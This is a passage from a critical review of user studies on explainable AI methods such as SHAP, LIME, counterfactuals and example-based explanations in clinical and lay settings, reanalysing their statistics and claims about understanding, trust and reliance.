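This matters most for the measure of influence. Participants changed an average of 0.81 places in their ranking after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. But the task was to name the five most important features, and the attribution display is almost such a list. A counterfactual with three features leaves two places for the participant to fill.

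Counterfactuals may also suit hospital patients less well than loan applicants, who can act on one by paying off a debt. In the paper's example, the patient would have fallen below the alarm threshold with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen. But turning down her oxygen would not make her safer, because the amount she receives is a sign of how ill she is. Nurses also already know that a patient with normal measurements would be at lower risk.

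Even so, 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together. Fifteen of those 18 included counterfactuals, and the same number included attributions. Clinicians who would not want a counterfactual alone may still find it useful alongside another type of explanation. But 30 of the 39 preferred seeing only the top few attributions to a full list.

### Nurses and physicians

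Before the first case, nurses rated the importance of having explanations at an average of 1.0 on the same scale, which has a maximum of 2, and physicians rated it at 1.50. Afterwards, the physicians' average rose to 1.89 (p = 0.017), while the nurses' average was still 1.0.

Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because physicians diagnose patients and plan treatment, so knowing the reason for an alarm helps them think. Nurses more often follow a set protocol, which an explanation is unlikely to change. The researchers cite earlier work in which physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly.

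This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The physicians' increase totals about seven steps on the scale across some 18 people. Brown and colleagues tested each group's change separately, and a significant change in only one group does not prove that the two groups differ. A participant's role also had no significant effect on trust or understanding. The study therefore gives a hospital some reason to expect nurses to care less about explanations, but hardly any reason to give them a different type.

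### Explanations for a decision about hospital admission

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, also found that clinicians liked attributions. They asked ten physicians at a hospital in Pavia, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases, to review records of COVID-19 patients from the same hospital. The models predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. For each patient, the physicians saw three explanations in random order:

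- a chart of SHAP scores for a "black-box" model;
- a small decision tree, built by a method called AraucanaXAI to imitate the same model around that patient;
- a Bayesian network, a separate model that represents how the features depend on each other and needs no added explanation.

The physicians rated whether each explanation was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision. SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. When asked which explanation suited the case best, the infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP 72 per cent of the time. The emergency physicians chose SHAP 44 per cent of the time and the tree 36 per cent. One emergency physician, who talked through his reasoning as he worked, said that the tree resembled his mental flowcharts.

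The difference between the specialties is less meaningful than it looks, because only five physicians made each specialty's 50 choices. Each physician accounts for 20 percentage points, so two people with different tastes could produce the whole gap. No two physicians who rated the same patients reached even moderate agreement in their ratings of any method.

SHAP may have succeeded partly because its format is simple. The two physicians who thought aloud spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 seconds on each tree. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review, reports that health professionals liked simple charts with features in order of their contribution, but found decimals and negative values confusing. SHAP charts are simple and ordered in this way, but they usually contain negative values.

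Explanations rated as understandable were not always rated as useful. The two ratings were positively correlated for most methods and groups, but among emergency physicians the correlation for the tree was only 0.17.

The most worrying result is that physicians accepted most of the incorrect predictions. Bergomi and colleagues chose five correct and five incorrect predictions for each physician, and the physicians agreed with 86 per cent on average, or 8.6 out of 10. Even if they accepted all five correct predictions, they must have accepted an average of at least 3.6 of the five incorrect ones, or 72 per cent. Even the two physicians who had expressed doubts about AI each agreed with 90 per cent of the predictions.

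Bergomi and colleagues read this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They may be right, but "incorrect" here means only that the prediction differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic. Another physician had made that decision, and might have decided differently on a day with more free beds. The physicians who thought aloud also found the incorrect cases much harder, so some of those cases were probably borderline. The physicians said whether they agreed only after seeing all three explanations, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore can't show whether SHAP, the tree or the network contributed to their agreement, or whether they would have agreed just as often without any explanation.

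### Similar patients as explanations

Neither study included similar cases. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, did, in a survey of 32 clinicians, about four-fifths of them nurses. Their model read the notes that staff write when a patient enters intensive care and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. Participants saw and compared four kinds of explanation:

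- words highlighted by LIME;
- words highlighted according to the network's attention weights, which control how much each word feeds into its internal calculations;
- the three most similar patients in the training data;
- short written reasons for and against the prediction, from the language model GPT-4.

Fifteen participants ranked the written reasons first, 12 ranked LIME first and nobody ranked attention first. Similar patients were the least popular for use in practice, but participants named them, along with the written reasons, more often than the highlights as something that increased their trust. Hou and Wang give similar patients an average rank of 4 out of 4, which can't be quite right. Everyone would have had to put them last, but the other three explanations account for only 27 of the 32 first places.

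That extra trust may not be deserved. The program retrieved only patients whose outcome matched the prediction, so if the model wrongly predicted that a patient would survive, the clinician would see three similar patients who had survived and none of the similar patients who had died. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that participants agreed with 76 per cent of the system's advice when it came with examples and 63 per cent when it came with feature contributions. Greater agreement is an improvement only if the additional advice they accepted was right.

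The participants' favourite explanations, written by GPT-4, were also among the least connected to the network that made the predictions. GPT-4 received the patient's note and the predicted outcome and wrote reasons that would fit, without access to the network's calculations. The attention highlights came straight from the network, but participants rated them the least reasonable and the hardest to understand, and several complained that they marked words such as "of" and "with". Attention weights may not be faithful to the network's calculations either, but the network could have been using those words, and the clinicians' complaints don't show whether it was. Hou and Wang had also removed obviously wrong or irrelevant explanations beforehand, so participants did not see the worst of GPT-4's reasons.

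Clinicians may also struggle to see how other patients relate to a prediction. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, ten people used a system that gave a percentage risk of relapse and explained it with other patients' records. Seven said that the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood the approach. The records were influential cases, which need not resemble the patient in question, so someone expecting similar patients would reasonably be puzzled.

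### A review that favours examples

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and concluded that example-based methods had given the most consistently positive results, which is surprising given the results above. Eleven studies used such methods, compared with 37 that used attributions. Attributions improved clinicians' opinions of a system more clearly than they improved diagnoses.

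The review uses "example-based" more broadly than this report does, to include counterfactuals. Five of the studies used counterfactuals, only two used influential training cases, and two used networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. A finding in favour of this category therefore may not apply to showing clinicians similar patients.

A bigger problem is the study that the review calls its strongest evidence, with 118 participants and a low risk of bias. The cited study, by Mertes and colleagues, recruited crowd workers, only eight of whom had any experience of health care. The review was meant to include only studies in which health professionals evaluated the explanations. It mentions at one point that these participants were not experts, yet it counts all 118 among its 861 clinicians. By the review's own rules, a study with fewer than ten clinicians has a high risk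 of bias, regardless of its design.

The review also reports that counterfactuals beat both LRP and LIME on every measure, including trust, although the difference in trust between counterfactuals and LIME was not significant. It cites the study as evidence about clinical decisions, but the main task was to guess the classifier's output, which is different from using a classifier to treat patients better.

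Without Mertes and colleagues, the main evidence for example-based methods comes from two small studies with the same lead author. In one, showing 16 readers similar cases raised their accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. In the other, ten clinicians did better when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, a format closer to a debate than to an example. Both results are encouraging, but neither study had enough clinicians to qualify for the review's low-risk category.

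The review also misclassifies some unfavourable evidence. In one study it describes, six clinicians became more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones after seeing scores for visual attributes and prototypes. The review counts this among the failings of attributions, although its own list of methods classes prototypes as example-based. It also uses the 86 per cent agreement in the study by Bergomi and colleagues against attributions, although those physicians had also seen a tree and a Bayesian network.

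Ud Din and colleagues' conclusion about attributions is better supported, because it does not depend on lay participants. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons classified brain tumours correctly in 82.5 per cent of cases alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The further gain from the map was not statistically significant. Yet the review cites the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as a benefit for diagnosis, so its count of 23 positive results among 34 studies of decisions probably includes some gains that came from the predictions rather than the explanations. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

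But heatmaps were tested more stringently than counterfactuals. Researchers asked whether a heatmap improved a diagnosis beyond the prediction alone, or changed what physicians did with real patients. Mertes and colleagues found that counterfactuals beat heatmaps, but their study had no group that saw only predictions. The review's evidence therefore supports doubts about heatmaps, but not yet the claim that clinicians would do better with examples or counterfactuals.

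### Images, notes and tables of measurements

The kind of data may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Sorting the main comparisons by data and by participants gives the following picture:

| Data | Lay participants | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Counterfactuals or similar examples preferred to attributions | No large direct comparison |
| Text | LIME preferred to similar examples | LIME preferred to similar patients |
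| Tables of features | Mixed results for counterfactuals and attributions | Attributions slightly preferred to counterfactuals |

For text, crowd workers in the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues preferred LIME to similar tweets, and Hou and Wang's clinicians preferred it to similar patients. But the same kind of crowd workers overwhelmingly chose similar examples for photographs. If expertise were the main reason the rankings differ, lay people should have preferred examples for text as well.

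The type of data might matter so much because scores in a table are attached to named features. A nurse who sees a high score for "respiratory rate" knows what to check and which values are dangerous. A bright patch on a scan has no name, so the viewer must guess what about it mattered. Examples are easier to use with scans, which anyone can compare at a glance. Comparing two long admission notes, or two patients with 55 measurements each, takes time that staff on a busy ward may not have.

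The study by Bergomi and colleagues fits this account, because its models used chest X-rays only after another program had turned them into named features such as "effusion" and "lung opacity". The physicians could read an attribution for an X-ray finding in the same way as one for age. Two small studies of prostate scans in the review also fit this account. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists responded well to explanations in terms of medical concepts.

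None of this is a direct test. The studies also differ in the quality of their explanations, and the prostate maps might have done well if they had marked the right places. The comparison missing from the table's upper right-hand corner would show a large group of radiologists heatmaps, similar scans and counterfactual scans for the same patients, including patients the model got wrong.

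## Tests of whether an explanation helps people predict the model

A person who finds an explanation clear may still be unable to predict what the model will do. Researchers test this ability in two ways. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and they predict the output for the altered version. For the loan model, researchers might tell participants that the bank refused a woman with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £20,000, and ask what it would have decided if she had owed only £10,000. Researchers can use the counterfactual test with any kind of explanation, including heatmaps.

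### Why the tests need a baseline and balanced cases

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to measure how much the explanation itself helps people predict a model's output. In three earlier studies they cite, participants predicted the output for the same case the explanation described. This can be trivially easy, because a LIME explanation often includes the predicted probability. In their own forward test, Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and tested people on another.

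People also learn from seeing a model's outputs without any explanation. Before Hase and Bansal showed participants an explanation, they correctly predicted 62.7 per cent of outputs for a model that used film reviews and 70.7 per cent for one that used tables of personal data. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Without these baselines, readers could not tell whether a score of 70 per cent after the explanations meant that the explanations had helped.

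The balance of cases matters because people can often solve the task themselves. The film-review model was right on 81 per cent of its test reviews, so in a random sample, a participant who judged every review correctly would match the model about 81 per cent of the time. Like Mertes and colleagues, Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, and told participants so. In the counterfactual test, half of the altered inputs kept the original prediction, so always answering "no change" would score 50 per cent.

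They also required people to answer every question. Otherwise, people would answer only when a rule applied, and a rule that covers very few cases could look excellent.

### Which explanations improved predictions

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants used one of five explanations at a time:

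- LIME, with the weights of five features;
- a rule from Anchors;
- a "decision boundary" explanation, which is a counterfactual with the last few steps that lead to it;
- a prototype, which is a typical case that the model treats as similar, with scores for the features that make it similar;
- a combination of all four.

The prototype explanation came from a network that Hase and Bansal built for the purpose. It turns an input x into a list of numbers g(x) and compares this list with stored prototypes. If $P_c$ is the set of prototypes for class c, the score for that class is

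$$f_c(x) = \max_{p \in P_c} e^{-\lVert g(x) - p \rVert^2}$$

The score is 1 when g(x) matches a prototype exactly and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The network chooses the class of the nearest prototype, so the example participants see determined the prediction. In an ordinary network, a similar training case does not determine the prediction in this way.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases, predicted the output for new ones, studied the same 16 cases again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they answered the same questions twice, the second time with an explanation of the model's original prediction on the screen. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by data and then by test. The last two columns give participants' average answers, from 1 to 7, to the question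 "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Rating, text | Rating, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
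| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only two of these changes were significant, those for LIME on tables (p = 0.014) and for prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Even these could be due to chance, because with 20 changes tested at the 5 per cent level, about one would be significant on average if no explanation helped anyone. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the tests could easily have missed a real improvement of five points.

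Four of the five explanations did better in the counterfactual test than in the forward test, and LIME did about equally well in both. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may help only when people can see them beside the input. Some participants said that they struggled during the forward test to remember what they had learned. Practice could also have contributed, because no group answered the counterfactual questions twice without explanations. But the forward test also gave people a second attempt, and the average change there was practically zero.

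The success of prototypes is encouraging for example-based explanations, but people in that group were predicting the prototype network, while the others were predicting an ordinary one. Although the two networks were about equally accurate, a network whose output depends on similarity to an example may be easier to predict when people can see the example. The result therefore doesn't show that similar cases would help people predict an ordinary network.

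One of the film-review questions shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Its prediction became negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". Only 7 of 13 answers were right. Anchors had identified "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive prediction, but that doesn't show what the model predicts without the word. LIME gave five words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them would make no difference.

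Participants' ratings did not reliably indicate which explanations helped. For tabular data, LIME had both the highest rating and the largest improvement, but the combination of all four methods had the second-highest rating and hardly any improvement. Hase and Bansal also checked whether people answered more accurately when they rated an explanation higher. For text, each extra point on the rating scale went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for tabular data was similar. They therefore found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but a moderately strong link is still possible, because at the top of the range for text, accuracy would be about 15 percentage points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 3.

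### Saliency maps for people who develop models

None of those five explanations was gradient-based, but *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested two that were, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. The 43 participants had some experience of machine learning and were given two tasks that a developer might face.

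In the first test, participants chose between two networks meant to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses and trains, so it had mostly learned to detect the wrong vehicles. In the second test, participants predicted whether a network's output would change if part of a photograph was blurred.

Im and colleagues also drew an idealised map using simple rules instead of gradients. For example, for the choice between networks, the map highlighted a vehicle if the network had detected a bus or train and some other object if it had not. Differences between the two networks' idealised maps always indicated the right answer, although nobody told participants the rules. Some participants saw maps only with the 32 practice examples, and others also saw them during the test.

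| Map | When participants saw it | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Idealised | Practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Idealised | Practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

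No map made a significant difference. The effect closest to significance was a harmful one. People who could see SmoothGrad maps during the test chose the better network less than half the time (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083 corrected for multiple comparisons).

But there were only about six people in each row. The published margin of error for the group without maps, 9.7 points, is what 90 independent answers would give, but those answers came from six people. If one person's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the margin is about 19 points. The study could therefore have missed even a large benefit, and the apparent harm from SmoothGrad may be due to chance. The idealised map is more informative, because if people can't use a map that practically contains the answer, the problem can't only be how accurately gradients describe a network.

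Only the idealised map helped people describe the models more accurately, and only in the first task, although Im and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations helped. In that task, 41.7 per cent of the people who saw the idealised map mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses and trains, compared with 16.7 per cent of those without maps and 12.5 per cent of those with real ones. Even this improvement is uncertain, because the 16.7 per cent is one person in six.

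In the blurring task, the maps seem to have made people's descriptions worse. When the network had found no bus or train in a photograph, blurring the photograph did not change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83.3 per cent noticed this, compared with 33.3 per cent of those with the idealised map and 12.5 per cent of those with real maps. One person who had used Grad-CAM wrote instead that the main problem was vehicles at an angle of more than 45 degrees. People with maps may have studied the details of each picture so closely that they missed a simple pattern across the pictures.

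### When trust and satisfaction do not follow understanding

Warren and colleagues had 127 participants predict the verdicts of an app for drivers who had been drinking. At the end, participants filled in Hoffman and colleagues' trust and satisfaction questionnaires, each with a possible total of 8 to 40.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
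| Trust | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |
| Satisfaction | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |

People who saw counterfactual explanations made significantly more correct predictions than people who were told only the outcome, but the difference was less than two questions out of 40. The counterfactual group did not predict significantly better than people who saw causal explanations, but reported much more trust and satisfaction than that group. The counterfactual group's trust was not significantly higher than the outcome-only group's (p = 0.10).

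A developer who relied only on the questionnaires would conclude that causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units", are worse than no explanation, but people who read them predicted the model's decisions at least as well as people who didn't. Warren and colleagues think people may have disliked these explanations because they add so little. They repeat the number of units, which the participant has just read, whereas a counterfactual gives a new number.

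None of the explanations taught people much. Accuracy rose between the training and test phases only for questions about gender and whether the stomach was full, regardless of the explanation. Predictions based on units of alcohol, weight or duration did not improve. Features with two possible values are evidently easier to learn about, so the type of feature in a counterfactual may matter as much as whether a counterfactual is used.

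*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite dissociation. It studied agents that had learned to play Pacman by trial and error. The researchers rewarded one agent under the game's normal rules, which make eating blue ghosts very valuable, another only for eating power pills, and another for staying alive. Participants saw five game positions for each agent and were asked to pick the object that mattered most to its strategy. Some also saw a counterfactual for each position, an edited picture meant to make the agent choose a different move.

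The average score, out of 3, was 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with counterfactuals from an older method and 1.65 with counterfactuals from the researchers' new method. But satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.77 without counterfactuals and a significantly lower 3.20 with the older ones. For the new method, Huber and colleagues report only that people were not more satisfied than the group without counterfactuals (p = 0.996). The test looked only for an increase, so a p-value this close to 1 implies that satisfaction was lower here too, and a test for a decrease would probably have been significant. Several participants complained about visual flaws in the edited pictures.

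The improvement in understanding was large but may be somewhat inflated. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who never looked at a counterfactual. This rule could not apply to the group without counterfactuals. They kept all 30 people in that group but only 23 in the group with the new method, and those 23 may have been more diligent on average. The new counterfactuals were meant to change the agents' moves but did so in only 46 to 59 per cent of cases, so participants learned something even though about half the pictures failed.

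Better understanding did not help people choose an agent either. When asked which of two agents would score more points or survive longer, all three groups did about equally well. Answering requires knowing both the game and the agent. An aggressive agent that hunts blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, but many people assume that longer survival means more points.

### Feeling able to predict and being able to

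It is not very surprising that trust and satisfaction differ from test scores, since neither is a claim about understanding. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, made a closer comparison by matching each test with a statement about the same ability. He asked 400 people in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. One group of 100 got no explanation. The other three groups, also of 100 each, saw either a complete points table for a simple model, SHAP scores for a neural network, or counterfactuals for the loan's amount and length.

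Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7: that they understood the algorithm, that they could change their application to get the loan, and that they could predict the result for another application. They then answered two factual questions about each statement. The table shows the average rating, followed by the average number of correct answers out of 2.

| Ability | No explanation | Points table | SHAP | Counterfactual |
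|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision | 4.06 / 1.06 | 4.90 / 1.36 | 4.45 / 1.52 | 3.98 / 1.16 |
| Changing the application | 3.97 / 0.49 | 4.84 / 1.36 | 4.46 / 0.55 | 4.86 / 1.05 |
| Predicting other applications | 3.93 / 0.78 | 5.02 / 1.22 | 4.31 / 0.80 | 4.36 / 0.56 |

People who saw SHAP scores felt better able to change their application but were no better at it. The scores showed that the loan amount mattered, but not which amount would be accepted. People who saw counterfactuals felt better able to predict other applications but were significantly worse at it than people with no explanation (p = 0.02). Only the points table improved every rating and every test score.

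John-Mathews concludes that counterfactuals can divert attention from the rest of the model and so be used to manipulate people. The drop is evidence of that risk, but it may have a less worrying cause. His questions about other applications concerned property and past loans, which the counterfactuals didn't mention. Participants could answer "I don't know", but this counted as not right even though it was the most justified answer for someone who had seen only the counterfactuals.

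Some of the right answers also went against common sense. A larger loan improved the applicant's chances, as did a shorter one, while owning life insurance instead of a car reduced them. A person who learned from a counterfactual that the model preferred larger loans might well have stopped trusting common sense on the other questions. John-Mathews does not separate wrong answers from "I don't know", so it is unclear whether these people were misled or had become more cautious, though their higher ratings make caution less likely. All 400 people considered the same refused application, and another case might have produced a different pattern.

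### Tests with help on the screen

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, found that understanding and trust rose together. Their counterfactuals changed the model's confidence but not its prediction. They defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, so it can be below 50 per cent. For example, the model was 57.8 per cent confident that a man in a service job earned less than $50,000, and 30.1 per cent when the researchers changed his job to manager.

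In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. Ninety participants were asked about a model that predicted income, and another 90 about a model that predicted which employees would leave. A third of each group saw counterfactuals in a table, a third saw a graph of how confidence changed with one feature, and a third saw no explanation. With both models, people who had either kind of explanation scored higher and reported more trust than people who had none.

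This is weaker evidence than it seems. The group without explanations saw no confidence scores, so they had almost no information to base their answers on. The others could see the explanations throughout the test, so they could look up whether the model was more confident about a manager or a service worker. The results show that most people could read the tables and graphs, and that they trusted the model more when they had some information about its confidence. To show that counterfactuals add to understanding, Le and colleagues would have needed a group that saw examples of confidence scores without counterfactuals.

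On-screen help also affects the main result of *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). The study compared ordinary counterfactuals, which give one new value for each changed feature, with counterfactuals that give a range of values. For the loan applicant, an ordinary counterfactual might give an income of £35,500, while a range might be £35,500 to £40,000. A third group saw SHAP scores, and a fourth saw no explanation.

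The study was between subjects, although the abstract wrongly describes a within-subjects design, in which all 236 participants would have seen every type of explanation. According to the methods section, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the four groups, and the analysis compares these groups.

Participants worked through three sets of questions about house prices:

1. They saw a house's features, the model's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price.
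2. They saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. They then saw the right answers and the explanation.
3. They saw only the features, and chose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price.

Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges improve understanding, because people who saw them made significantly smaller errors in the first set than people with no explanation. But participants could do well in the first set by copying the model's prediction from the screen. Only the second set tested whether people could predict the model, and the groups did not differ significantly on it.

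In the third set, people who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than people with no explanation, a form of reliance that Röber and colleagues call demonstrated trust. This reliance may also explain the first result. People generally made larger errors when they trusted their own estimates, so a group that stayed closer to the model's predictions would make smaller errors even if it understood the model no better. The extra reliance disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

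The advantage of ranges over single values is also unproven. Single counterfactuals reduced errors in the first set by about three-quarters as much as ranges did, though their effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues acknowledge that the types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, but write that their results firmly establish that ranges are superior. The data support the more modest claim that ranges had a detectable effect on people's estimates and reliance, and that single values may have had a similar but smaller one.

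### What people read into an explanation

A person can understand everything in an explanation and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 200 people from the United Kingdom each judged four explanations of a model that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, they read one statement that it settled and one that it left open, and chose between "true", "false" and "cannot infer from the explanation". The models were simple enough to confirm that all the explanations were faithful.

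For instance, a bar chart showed how important each feature was to the model overall. A person can use it to tell whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether higher insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of each feature's effect. Similarly, a counterfactual shows a change that would alter the result, but not how important the changed features are compared with the others.

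| Explanation | Correct about what it contains | Correct that it leaves something open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how two features change the prediction | 85% | About 24% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures come from the published regression coefficients. All are below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the three answers, so most participants were confidently or carelessly inferring too much. With the importance chart and the model itself, but not with counterfactuals, people who drew an unjustified conclusion were significantly more confident than those who saw that they could not tell.

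Participants rated the two-feature map and the importance chart as easier to understand than counterfactuals. These ratings matched how well people understood what each explanation contained, but people also over-interpreted the easier explanations most. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an explanation can mislead people because it is easy to understand.

A simpler possibility is that people choose "cannot infer" more often when an explanation confuses them, which lowers their score on what it contains and raises their score on what it leaves open. Counterfactuals would then look safer even if nobody had understood their limits. Each participant also judged only one statement of each kind per explanation, and the statements differed between explanations, so some may have been harder. The finding that people over-interpret all four is more secure than the ranking.

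Participants' written reasons in the study by Le and colleagues show how such mistakes happen. In one question, a lower daily rate of pay made the model more confident that an employee would leave. The choices were 200, 201 and 247, so the answer was 200, the lowest. Some people who had seen a table showing a rate of 400 chose 247 because it was closest to 400. They treated the counterfactual as a case to match, when its purpose was to show the direction of an effect. Graphs largely prevented this mistake but led to another, because many people would not extend a straight line beyond the values shown.

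### Where ratings and test scores agree

| Study and comparison | Ratings or reliance | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| **Agree** | | |
| Hase and Bansal: LIME on tables | Highest of five | Higher |
| John-Mathews: points table against none | Higher | Higher |
| John-Mathews: counterfactuals, changing the application | Higher | Higher |
| Le and colleagues: counterfactuals against none | Trust higher | Higher |
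| **Differ** | | |
| Hase and Bansal: four explanations combined | Among the highest | No clear change |
| Warren and colleagues: counterfactual against causal | Trust and satisfaction higher | No clear difference |
| Huber and colleagues: new counterfactuals against none | Satisfaction no higher, probably lower | Higher |
| John-Mathews: SHAP, changing the application | Higher | No clear change |
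| John-Mathews: counterfactuals, predicting other applications | Higher | Lower |
| Röber and colleagues: ranges against none | Reliance higher | No clear change in predicting the model |

In most of the cases where people's judgments of an explanation matched their test results, the explanation contained the answers to the test. The points table covered every feature in John-Mathews's questions, his counterfactuals gave the loan amount and length that would work, and Le and colleagues let people consult the explanation as they answered. People seem fairly good at judging whether an explanation gives them information they can use directly, but worse at judging whether they have learned enough from it to predict a case it doesn't cover.

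LIME on tables only partly fits this pattern, because some of its improvement came from new cases that people had to judge from memory. In the study by John-Mathews, people who saw counterfactuals felt more capable of changing a loan application and of predicting the result of a different one, but they were right only about changing it. This is the best evidence for the pattern because the participants, explanations and rating scale were the same for both abilities.

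## Decision tasks that test whether people trust the right predictions

A doctor using a diagnostic model seldom has to predict its output, because the output is already on her screen. She has to decide whether to act on it. Researchers recreate this decision by showing people an input, the model's prediction and an explanation, and asking them to accept or reject the prediction. The researchers know which predictions are right, so they can score right and wrong ones separately. The difference between the two acceptance rates is a convenient summary:

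$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

In the earlier example of 100 cases, Anna accepted everything and Carl accepted at random, so both have a D of 0. Beth's D is about 76 percentage points. If half of the predictions are wrong, a person's accuracy is 50 per cent plus half of D. An explanation that raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions by the same amount increases reliance but leaves D unchanged.

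### Similar photographs and heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 lay people. About half judged a network's labels for photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the others judged its labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. One group saw nothing more, and each of the other groups also saw one of the following:

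- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, which marks the small set of pixels that gives the network the most confidence in its label;
- a map of the most conspicuous object in the photograph, made by a separate program that ignores the classifier;
- the three most similar training photographs from the class that the network had predicted.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

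Each person judged 30 photographs. On average, a third had correct labels, a third were ordinary photographs with wrong labels, and a third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. The first two columns for each collection cover only ordinary photographs, and the third column also includes the adversarial images. All figures are percentages.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong rejected | ImageNet: overall accuracy | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong rejected | Dogs: overall accuracy |
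|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.62 | 60.80 | 72.44 | 75.14 | 41.71 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.14 | 59.38 | 72.58 | 77.85 | 39.47 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.67 | 60.31 | 73.85 | 79.03 | 32.48 | 56.67 |
| Conspicuous object | 83.77 | 60.42 | 72.06 | 71.17 | 46.18 | 61.67 |
| Three similar photographs | 89.28 | 63.33 | 76.08 | 79.56 | 33.01 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs were the most accurate, significantly more so than people shown Grad-CAM or the object map. Their 3.6-point lead over people who saw only the classifier's confidence is less certain, because the published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about the same size. The heatmaps made little difference to overall accuracy, and the object map, which ignored the classifier, did about as well as Grad-CAM. People learn very little from a heatmap that marks the main object,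 since they can already see the object.

The experiment may understate the value of examples. Before every question, all participants read a definition of the predicted class and saw three random training photographs from it. The group without explanations therefore also had examples, so the study measured only how much the most similar photographs helped beyond the random ones.

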